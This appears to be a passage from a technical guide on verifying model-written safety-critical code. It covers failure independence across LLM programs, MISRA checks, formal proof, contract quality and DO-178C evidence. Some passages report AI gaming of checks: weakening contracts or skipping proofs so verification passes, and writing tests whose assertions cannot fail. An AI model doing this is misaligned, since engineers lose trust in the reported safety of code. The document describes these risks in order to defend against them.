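A single program from OpenAI's Codex tool would have done better than the average group, since none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs. However, the researchers learned this only by comparing the programs with a reference, and a program can pass a million tests and still have faults.

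### Evidence from 224 problems

Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, with one attempt per combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests.

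They measured common-mode failure separately for each pair of programs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share an average of 0.9 failures. If they share all three, that is 3 standard deviations above the expected number.

On ordinary tests, the average pair scored 2.04 standard deviations above the agreement expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, it scored 3.39. This suggests that programs agree more closely in their mistakes on difficult inputs, though part of the increase comes from the number of tests, because the highest possible score with T tests is √(T−1). Each problem had ten ordinary tests, which allow a score of at most 3, and an average of 20.6 edge cases, which allow about 4.4. As a share of the maximum,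 the score rises only from about 0.68 to 0.77.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the value of voting as the ratio of the improvement it achieved to the improvement it would have achieved if the versions had failed independently. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two improvements were equal.

| Kind of group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
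| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the largest difference. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made very little difference. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were relatively unrelated, achieved 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, a five-version vote did worse than a single program on average.

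The absolute gains were small. Average reliability, which the paper defines as the share of programs or groups that pass every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct. Averaging over problems may explain some of the difference, but the comparisons between kinds of group are more trustworthy than the reliability levels.

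No combination of models beat the strongest model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Adding a weaker model can make the result worse by outvoting the stronger one, even when the two have different faults.

Programs that fail on different inputs may have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Pairwise failure counts can therefore make the reasoning behind programs look more independent than it was.

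The study didn't include the largest frontier models. The problems it used have precise descriptions, so it can't measure how much ambiguity adds to shared failures. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing programs before release can catch faults that a vote would miss. In the table of three-program groups, the vote is wrong on the 419 inputs in 5,406 groups. In 4,590 of these, one program is right and disagrees with the other two. A developer who investigated the disagreement could find the fault, while a run-time vote would overrule the correct program. In the other 816 groups, about 5% of all groups in the table, the fault produces no disagreement. This calculation assumes that the comparison includes at least one of the 419 inputs and that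 the developer resolves the disagreement correctly.

Disagreement can also reveal a problem in the specification. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) looked for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. They had a model translate each requirement into logic five times. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, to look for a machine state that one translation allowed and another ruled out.

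One requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C but did not specify whether the end points were acceptable. The translations disagreed, and the solver returned 33 and 40 as the values on which they differed. The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and after a model reworded them, all the translations of each one agreed. This shows that the new wording is clearer to the model, but an engineer still has to confirm that it describes what the machine should do.

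Agreement between programs is much weaker evidence that code is correct than it looks. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 programs for a task that asked for the removal of "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection or keeping the first. All 20 programs kept the first copy, although an example in the task showed that this was wrong. A method that relied only on agreement would have treated this as the strongest possible support for the wrong answer. Their proposed method also groups programs by behaviour, but it caught the error because it checks each group against the examples in the task.

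Different models can also produce the same security weaknesses. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models on identical prompts for small automation scripts. Every script that watched a folder had a weakness that could give access to files outside that folder. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would not reveal this weakness, because all the scripts would behave as expected.

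### A procedure for comparing versions

These results suggest the following order of work for an important component:

1. Measure the strongest single model first, using held-out tests. A group that includes weaker models may do worse than this model alone.
2. Generate versions with different strong models before trying different languages. Changes to the prompt are the least useful kind of variation.
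3. Test each version separately and discard the poor ones, since a vote should not have to compensate for faults that ordinary testing can find.
4. Run the remaining versions on many valid inputs, with extra attention to boundary values, and record every disagreement.
5. Settle each disagreement by reading the specification or working out the answer independently. If the specification allows both answers and the difference matters, reword it and generate the versions again.
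6. Where a trusted reference exists, count how many versions fail on each input and compare the shared failures with the number expected under independence. Use the measured rate of majority failure to estimate the benefit of a vote, never 3p² − 2p³ alone.

An output needs other checks even if every version agrees on it. A developer can calculate some expected outputs by hand, test general properties or ask a specialist to review the difficult parts. For the radar program, a reviewer who knew geometry could have asked how each version handled a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees.

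Agreement between versions cannot replace this work where a failure could kill someone. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the levels of reliability life-critical software requires.

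## Static analysis and formal proof

Static analysis examines code without running it, so its conclusions can cover every input, while tests and comparisons between versions cover only chosen inputs. *Formal proof* shows mathematically that code meets a specification written in logic. The table lists the main checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What the result assumes |
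|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The code is well formed and uses values as their types allow | The compiler works correctly |
| Coding rules | The tool found none of the forbidden constructs | The tool recognises them reliably |
| Sound analysis of run-time errors | No execution contains an error of the kinds covered, such as division by zero | The analyser has the right input ranges and a correct description of memory and outside functions |
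| Model checking | A property holds in every state the model can reach | The model behaves like the program |
| Deductive proof | Every permitted input gives a result that meets the contract | The contract is right, callers and called functions respect theirs, and the compiler and hardware work as expected |

The stronger checks don't replace the weaker ones. A function can have a complete proof and still break a coding rule.

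### Compilers and coding rules

A C compiler catches misspelled names and many misuses of types, but it silently converts between numeric types. If a program stores −1 in an unsigned 8-bit variable, the variable holds 255, so a small negative motor command becomes a large positive one. MISRA C and MISRA C++, rule sets from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, restrict such conversions and other constructs that often cause faults. Some rules are advisory, but a project that breaks a "required" rule of MISRA C must justify the exception in writing.

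Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots to each write a C++ program that calculates checksums, which detect corrupted data, and complies fully with MISRA C++. None of the programs complied. PC-lint Plus, a commercial analysis tool, found 13 violations in DeepSeek's program, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Microsoft Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but was the only one that didn't compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, where the compiler converts eight small constants to unsigned bytes without changing their values. The ranking means little because each chatbot wrote only one program and the models are now old.

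*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) used newer models and MISRA C. Six tools each wrote three programs for each of two tasks, CRC-16 and COBS. CRC-16 is a short checksum calculation. COBS encodes data without zero bytes so that a zero byte can mark the end of a message. It requires careful memory handling.

| Tool | CRC-16 violations per program | CRC-16 programs that worked first time | COBS violations per program | COBS programs that worked first time |
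|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

On COBS, Claude's programs had the fewest violations, but two of the three put extra zeros in the output. Öztop suggests that Claude may prioritize coding standards over working logic. The CRC-16 results don't support this, because there Claude had the most violations and all its programs worked. Three programs per task are too few to establish whether such a trade-off exists. ChatGPT had more violations than Claude on COBS partly because it wrote an unrequested decoder.

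Violation counts don't show how serious each violation is. Of the 132 violations on COBS, 68 broke an advisory rule that a function should have a single exit. Only three involved pointer arithmetic that can produce an invalid memory address, which is far more dangerous than having multiple exits.

Checking code against the rules therefore shows whether it avoids certain risky constructs, but not whether it computes the right answer. The rules also make stronger analysis possible. For example, a ban on function pointers lets a tool determine from the source text which functions a module can call.

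### Analysing every execution

A sound analyser calculates a range of possible values for each variable and reports every operation that might fail within those ranges. EVA, part of the Frama-C platform for analysing C code, works this way. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and a program divides by x − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only ranges gets −10 to 10 for x − x and −9 to 11 for the divisor. It therefore gives a false warning about division by zero, which developers have to investigate. However, if a sound analyser gives no warnings, the code has no errors of the kinds it covers, which an ordinary rule checker cannot guarantee.

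A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of the program can reach. For a controller, the model might contain its operating modes and the events that move it between them. If a property fails, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. A single 32-bit variable has about 4.3 billion possible values, so developers often restrict the variables' ranges in the model, and the result then applies only to the restricted version.

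### Proving a small function

This C function limits a motor command to the range from −max to max. The comment above it is a *contract* in ACSL, a specification language for C.

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= max;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures -max <= cmd <= max ==> \result == cmd;
    ensures cmd > max ==> \result == max;
    ensures cmd < -max ==> \result == -max;
*/
int limit(int cmd, int max) {
    if (cmd > max) { return max; }
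    if (cmd < -max) { return -max; }
    return cmd;
}
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition*, which every caller must satisfy. The `ensures` lines are the *postcondition*, which the function must satisfy in return. The `assigns` line forbids changes to any other data. The prover must show four things:

1. If cmd is above max, the function returns max. The first and third `ensures` lines must not demand anything else, and they don't, because the precondition guarantees that −max is no greater than max.
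2. If cmd is below −max, the function returns −max.
3. Otherwise cmd is already in range, and the function returns it unchanged.
4. Calculating −max cannot overflow. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so negating a non-negative number is always safe.

Without the precondition, the `ensures` lines could contradict each other. If max = −5 and cmd = 0, the second would require a result of −5 and the third a result of 5.

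Frama-C's WP tool automates this reasoning. It works backwards from the postcondition through the code to find the condition that must hold at the start. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the precondition but violate that condition. If it shows that none exist, the proof is complete. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

Here is another version of the same function:

```c
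int limit(int cmd, int max) {
    int size = (cmd < 0) ? -cmd : cmd;
    int out = cmd;
    if (size > max) {
        out = (cmd > 0) ? max : -max;
    }
    return out;
}
```

The function fails when cmd is −2,147,483,648, because the matching positive number doesn't fit in the variable. C leaves the result of this overflow undefined, and on most machines negation gives −2,147,483,648 again. That is not greater than max, so the function returns the most extreme command possible without limiting it. A million random values of cmd have about a 0.02% chance of including this one, although a tester who always tries the smallest integer would find the fault. The prover finds it without running any test cases, because the precondition doesn't rule out the overflow. The faulty version also satisfies MISRA's single-exit rule, which the correct version breaks.

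Sound analysis would also catch this overflow, but it would miss a version that returns max for large negative commands, because that mistake causes no run-time error. Only a check against the contract or a test with a large negative command would reveal it.

A proof is only as good as its contract. Suppose the author had replaced the three `ensures` lines with one:

```c
ensures -max <= \result <= max;
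```

The correct function satisfies this specification, but so do some incorrect ones, even though it looks like the safety requirement. A function that always returns 0 would pass while leaving the motor unable to move, as would one that always returns max, which would run the motor at the limit whatever the operator asked for.

### FORGE

Writing contracts takes expertise, and few safety-critical projects use languages designed for proof. FORGE, a system that Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built, lets a model write ordinary Java and derives the formal models automatically. It works as follows:

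1. Claude Opus 4.8 receives the requirements and writes the Java in five stages, from the overall structure to the detailed logic. It may use only a restricted set of Java constructs, and it records which code implements each requirement.
2. Ordinary tools compile the code, check that every requirement has some code attached and enforce the restrictions.
3. A modelling toolchain parses the Java and converts it into a state machine. From the Java and the state machine it generates input for three checkers.
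4. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, checks a contract for each transition between modes. FDR4, a model checker, looks for deadlocks and endless internal loops. Isabelle, a theorem prover, establishes that certain properties always hold and that every state has an available operation.
5. A separate audit rejects trivial contracts, such as one containing only the word "true".
6. The toolchain turns each failure into an instruction about a particular part of the Java, and Claude revises the code. FDR4 supplies a counterexample, Dafny the clause it could not prove, and Isabelle the goal that remained unproved.

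Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published robot designs, with five full runs of each.

| Case | Requirements | Lines of Java | Verified on a single pass | Rounds needed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot that turns away from obstacles | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 2 to 3 |

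All 15 full runs ended with code that passed every check. The checks took up to about 15 minutes per run, not counting the time Claude took.

The 30 failures on a single pass are weak evidence of faulty logic, because none of the chemical-robot programs compiled and every ground-robot program used a name that clashed with a reserved word during verification. In a better comparison, Claude received feedback from the compiler and the toolchain but did not see the results of the three checkers or the audit. All 15 of those runs ended with code that failed at least one checker. Only Dafny rejected the code in six of them and only Isabelle in two, so dropping either checker would have let failing code through.

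Some of these failures were harmless in practice. In the chemical robot, Isabelle flagged a final mode in which the program correctly did nothing. Claude added an idle step to that mode, which completed the proof but fixed no bug in the Java.

Nobody has proved that the conversion from Java to the formal models preserves meaning, so a proof about the model might not hold for the program. The toolchain also generates the Dafny contracts from the Java. If Claude misreads a distance threshold in the requirements, the contract may contain the same wrong threshold and the proof will still succeed. The requirement check can't catch this because it only detects missing code. All three cases are controllers from the same family of robot models, and Claude was the only language model tested. Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review.

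### Contracts for C code

Much safety-critical software is in C, and people have usually written the contracts for it by hand. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) studies two modules from Scania trucks. One warns the driver when steering fluid is low, and the other blocks a gearbox when the motor might run too fast.

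Frama-C proved that the engineers' code met its contracts, with 80 conditions for the steering module and 86 for the gearbox. But the gearbox module broke required MISRA rules in six places, four of which were missing braces. Amilon and colleagues attribute such violations to Scania's adapted version of the rules, not to unsafe behaviour.

Specifying and verifying each module took about two person-weeks. The steering module has 88 lines of C and 236 lines of function contracts, including contracts for the outside functions it calls. The researchers struggled with poorly written requirements and used the existing code to resolve ambiguities. This was practical, but it could have carried a mistake from the code into the contract.

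Amilon and colleagues added an interface contract that lists the outside functions a module may call and the order in which it may call them, because a contract on a function's result doesn't restrict what the function calls. Their tool checks which functions are called but not yet the order.

They also asked two models to write the modules. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gearbox code passed every check. GPT-4o's gearbox code passed the proof but failed the MISRA check. For the steering module, the proof timed out on both models' code, so it is unknown whether that code was correct. The published results cover only six programs.

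Researchers need many verified functions to measure this ability properly, and public examples are rare. For *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched 25.7 million C files and found 2,958 with ACSL annotations. Of these, 1,180 did not depend on other files, and only 292 passed verification unchanged. Gemini 2.0 Flash repaired another 177 files. The dataset has 506 C functions with contracts, most of them short and none dependent on other functions.

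Gemini's repair instructions were to change the contracts and leave the code alone unless changing it was essential. Changing the contracts is a quick way to make a proof succeed, but it can turn a fault in the code into a requirement. Hertzberg and colleagues inspected every pair by hand, which reduces this risk.

### Proving a given specification

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) separates three jobs: writing the specification, writing code to satisfy it and proving that the code does so. Progress is clearest on the proof. DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, supplies the specification and code, so the model only has to add the missing hints the prover needs. The best model originally completed about 68% of the programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best model in a later evaluation completed about 89%, and about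 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of the models tested.

Writing both the code and the proof is harder for models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 such problems in Dafny, Verus (a tool for proving Rust programs) and Lean (a theorem prover that is also a programming language). The success rate was lowest in Lean, at 27% when the benchmark appeared. Newer models may do much better.

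Larger programs are also harder to verify because each proof depends on the contracts of other functions. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark on which success fell by 92% when proofs had to cross function boundaries. Many Dafny tasks are too small to raise this problem. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that tasks in two commonly used sets average 19 lines.

### Proof checkers as selectors

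If the contract is correct, a proof checker is a nearly ideal selector. It accepts only candidates with a valid proof, so its false-accept rate is zero, and an accepted program is correct even if only one candidate in a thousand is. Extra attempts use more compute but don't add a risk of accepting an incorrect program. The checker may still reject correct programs when the prover fails to find a proof.

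A proof checker can also guide a model as it writes code. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger et al., 2024) had a model write Dafny programs one line at a time and programs in Coq, another theorem prover, one command at a time. It ran the checker on each partial program as soon as a verdict was possible and dropped any branch with an error, since no later line could repair the error. On 15 small problems with a limit of 5,000 generated tokens, its success rate was over 30 percentage points higher than that of sampling whole programs.

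The guarantee is lost if the model can change what it has to prove. It might weaken the contract, simplify the code or use a Dafny setting that skips a proof. Brandfonbrener and colleagues guarded against this with a hidden theorem whose proof worked only if the model had proved the requested property. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers compared each output with the original to see whether the model had altered the code or its contract. With many candidates, the simplest protection is to keep the contract in a file the model cannot edit.

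When a model writes both the code and its contract, generating candidates until one passes tends to select weak contracts, because they are easier to prove. FORGE's first templates produced contracts that were always true. Without the audit, its first drafts could have passed immediately even though the checkers had proved nothing.

### Wrong and empty specifications

The most serious objection to formal proof is that it moves the problem from the code to the contract, which may itself be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote ACSL contracts for programs known to be wrong. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid contract that matched the original requirement. Most of the other contracts did not let the wrong program pass, but some did. A model that sees the code while writing the contract can copy the code's mistakes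 into it. Among the GPT-5.4-mini contracts that let a wrong program pass, 17 in one setting and 21 in another contained the program's mistake, while 12 and 13 were merely too weak.

Weak conditions are common too. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested the conditions that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B inserted into correct programs. The model scored 0.89 for whether the conditions could run, 0.63 for whether they held on correct programs, and 0.26 for whether they were strong enough to reject faulty programs. One typical weak condition required a list's length to be at least zero, which is true of every list.

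Defenders of formal proof reply that people can check a contract more easily than code. That is true of some functions, but the Scania contracts were longer than the programs. A better reply is that developers can test contracts, just as they test code:

- **Try known answers.** The contract should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. For a command of 50 and a limit of 100, the weak version of `limit`'s contract accepts a result of 0, which exposes the gap. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a study in which running specifications caught errors that a model acting as judge had missed.
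- **Try faulty programs.** If a mutant satisfies the contract but behaves wrongly, the contract is too weak.
- **Find a permitted input.** If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it and every program passes.
- **Search for disagreements.** In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model tries to find a situation where the specification permits something the original request forbids, or demands something it never asked for.

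These checks can reveal errors but cannot prove that a contract matches what its users want. *SWE-Proof* identifies such mismatches as the main cause of failure when models write their own specifications. Someone who understands the task should therefore write or approve the contract before seeing the code.

### Hardware, timing and faulty tools

A proof about source code also leaves out much of the physical system. Scania's scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds. The contracts cover what a module must do when called, but not whether it finishes in time. FORGE's models can include a delay in the required behaviour, but they do not measure how long the Java takes on a particular processor. The proof of `limit` does not check that `cmd` reaches the function correctly or that `max` is safe for the motor, so it would still hold if a faulty sensor supplied the wrong command or an engineer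 set `max` too high.

The best reply is to state these assumptions and check each by other means. Developers can analyse the program's longest possible running time, test the compiled program on the real hardware and add runtime checks. The Scania gearbox module, for example, runs with memory-safety checks enabled in the truck's control unit. The proof still helps because it rules out one explanation when a physical test fails.

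Proof tools can also be wrong. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used a solver to check 174 control programs written by a model. The translator kept old values for code it could not translate, so the tool wrongly proved one property for 63 programs, including the best one. After the fault was fixed, the tool did not prove that property for any of the 174. A second, independent checker makes such errors easier to find. Developers can also run the tool on a program they know is wrong, such as the version of `limit` that overflows, and confirm that the proof fails.

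## How much evidence safety-critical software needs

Software is *safety-critical* if its failure could kill or injure people. It controls aircraft engines, car brakes, chemical plants and medical devices. Its developers usually have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe, and they do so by following their industry's standard. Each standard grades software by the harm a failure could cause and requires more evidence at higher grades.

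| Standard | Field | Grades, from least to most strict | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Level E to level A | Severity, from no effect on safety to catastrophe |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk |
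| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to class C | Whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or serious injury or death |

A is the strictest grade for aircraft software but the least strict for medical software. IEC 61508 also covers many fields that have no standard of their own. Ladkin (2025) told a mailing list of safety engineers in *AI Hallucination Cases* that car companies wrote ISO 26262 after deciding they could not adapt IEC 61508 to their products.

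The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the law, according to the agency's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A developer who chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level.

### From requirement to test

Suppose an electric motor moves an aircraft's cargo door. A high-level requirement states that the motor may run only while an operator holds a switch (A), and only if the parking brake is on (B) or maintenance mode is active (C). Engineers turn this into a low-level requirement precise enough to program from: the output `run` is true exactly when A and (B or C) is true.

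DO-178C requires *traceability*, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow the links from each requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, and from the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for, such as the decoder that ChatGPT wrote in Öztop's experiment.

DO-178C uses the term *derived requirement* for a requirement that comes from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement. For example, engineers who store a motor command as a 32-bit integer must decide how to handle the smallest possible value, which broke one version of the `limit` function. Developers must record each derived requirement and report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, because a reasonable programming decision may create a hazard elsewhere.

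Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) note in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that an undocumented derived requirement (one that comes from a design decision) will probably have no test, and that comparing the tests with the list of requirements won't reveal the gap. A language model makes many such decisions as it writes a program, so someone has to identify them and write them down.

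DO-178C also requires *independence* for many checks, which means that someone other than an item's author verifies it. The number of these checks rises with the software level. Asking a model to review its own program in a new session would give much weaker protection, because a common-mode failure could affect both the program and the review.

### Coverage at each level

Hayhurst and colleagues describe the coverage that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, requires. DO-178C keeps the same levels and coverage measures.

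| Objective | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tests cover every low-level requirement | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tests run every statement | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Every decision comes out both true and false | yes | yes | no | no |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | yes | no | no | no |

One test is enough to run the only statement in the door example. Decision coverage needs two, one in which the motor runs and one in which it doesn't. If the brake is on in both tests and only the switch changes, a program that never checks the brake or maintenance mode will pass both.

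*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. These four tests are enough for A and (B or C):

| Test | Switch held (A) | Brake on (B) | Maintenance mode (C) | Motor should run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

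Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for the door but very large for some real software. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A programs from five aircraft systems, in which about 81% of the logical expressions had a single condition but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests, while testing every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second.

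However, full MC/DC doesn't show that the logic is right. If a programmer leaves out the brackets and writes `a and b or c`, Python and many other languages read it as (A and B) or C. This version passes all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on it. But in maintenance mode the door moves with nobody holding the switch, perhaps while a mechanic is standing in the doorway.

Changing test 2 so that the switch is released, the brake is off and maintenance mode is on would expose the fault, because the faulty program then runs the motor when it shouldn't. The changed set still has four tests and full MC/DC for the correct expression. The same program can therefore pass one test suite and fail another, even when both have full MC/DC.

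Coverage helps even less when code is missing. Suppose the door must also stop if a sensor detects an obstacle, but nobody programmed this. The missing code contains no statements or conditions to cover, so the four tests still reach 100% coverage. A test written from the requirement would fail. If the engineers never wrote the requirement, that test won't exist, and only a new analysis of the door's hazards is likely to reveal the omission.

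For this reason, DO-178C counts only the coverage achieved by tests written from requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that people who write tests from the code tend to treat its actual output as the expected output. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an extreme example of a test that a language model might produce. It calls a temperature-conversion function, then calls it again to get the "expected" answer. The test raises coverage, but its assertion can never fail.

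Tests that cover all of the source code may still leave parts of the compiled program untested. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that, in code with a lot of logic, tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the compiled statements. At level A, developers must do additional checks if the compiler produces instructions that they can't trace directly to the source.

### The limits of failure-free testing

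The standards rely on this kind of evidence partly because testing alone cannot measure very low failure rates. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of *demands*, the occasions on which it has to act. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After a million tests, the bound is 3 failures per million demands if no test failed, and about 4.7 per million if one did. The calculation assumes that each situation is as frequent in the tests as in real use, that the oracle detects every failure, and that the program doesn't change. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 radar programs never failed on a million random inputs. This result bounds their failure rate on that kind of random input, but may be a poor guide to their failure rate with a real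 radar.

Choosing among candidates weakens the result further. Suppose that 20 candidates each fail on 3 demands per million, and that their failures are independent. Each has a 5% chance of passing a million tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who reports only that candidate's result will make it look safer than it is. Keeping 95% confidence requires raising the bound on the selected candidate's failure rate from 3/n to about 6/n, since −ln(0.05/20) is 5.99. Measuring that candidate's failure rate with held-out tests avoids this correction.

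Aviation regulators generally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would still need over 340 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

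Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Claiming much higher reliability requires strong evidence besides the tests.

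One reply is that developers often have such evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), consider what follows if careful development or proof gives good reason to think that a program contains no faults at all. Let q be the probability of this before testing. If the program does have a fault and fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n tests and then fails on the next demand is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which can never exceed about 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Since the program passes all the tests with probability at least q, its chance of failing on the next demand is at most about

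(1 − q) / (q × e × n)

With q = 0.9 and a million failure-free tests, this is about 4 in 100 million. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the figure would be about 1 in a million, so the prior evidence reduces it by a factor of about 24.

But the prior evidence has to be extremely strong to reach the aviation target. If each hour counts as one demand and a team can run 10,000 hours of tests, q must be at least 99.997% to show that the chance of failure in the next hour is below one in a billion. Few people could justify that much confidence in a complicated program, whether a person or a model wrote it.

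The claim that a program has no faults is easier to justify if the program is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems in which a complicated controller works alongside a simple backup that may be free of faults. If the controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup contains any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million. These probabilities can be multiplied even if faulty programs tend to fail on the same demands, because a backup without faults works on every demand, including those on which the controller fails. The calculation requires sound estimates of both probabilities, and the backup must be able to make the system safe on its own.

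A developer could use this arrangement for model-written code by having the model write the complicated controller and formally verifying a small program that shuts the system down. Confidence in the system would then depend mostly on the verified program and its specification.

### When a tool needs qualification

A test runner, a compiler or a language model can make mistakes too. *Tool qualification* is the evidence that a safety standard requires before developers may rely on a tool's output without checking it separately. For aircraft software, DO-330 sets out how to produce this evidence. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says a tool needs qualification when developers use it to meet a DO-178C objective and don't verify its output.

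The amount of evidence depends on the software level and on what the tool does. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, the least strict. The levels below come from a table in the FAA guidance.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
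| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that produce code must meet the strictest requirements because they can introduce a fault into the aircraft's software, while a checking tool can only miss an existing one.

Whether a language model needs qualification therefore depends on how engineers use its output. If it writes the door program and engineers carry out every check that DO-178C requires, the model needs no qualification because they are relying on those checks. If they let the model's approval replace a code review, they are relying on the model and must qualify it. Skimming the code doesn't count as checking it. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) list trusting such tools too much among the risks of using them for safety-critical engineering, along with rejecting them without good reason.

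Qualifying a tool is demanding even when its behaviour is well defined. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs by formal methods, lists what DO-330 would require of it:

- a document stating what the tool should do and what it doesn't cover;
- a plan for verifying the tool;
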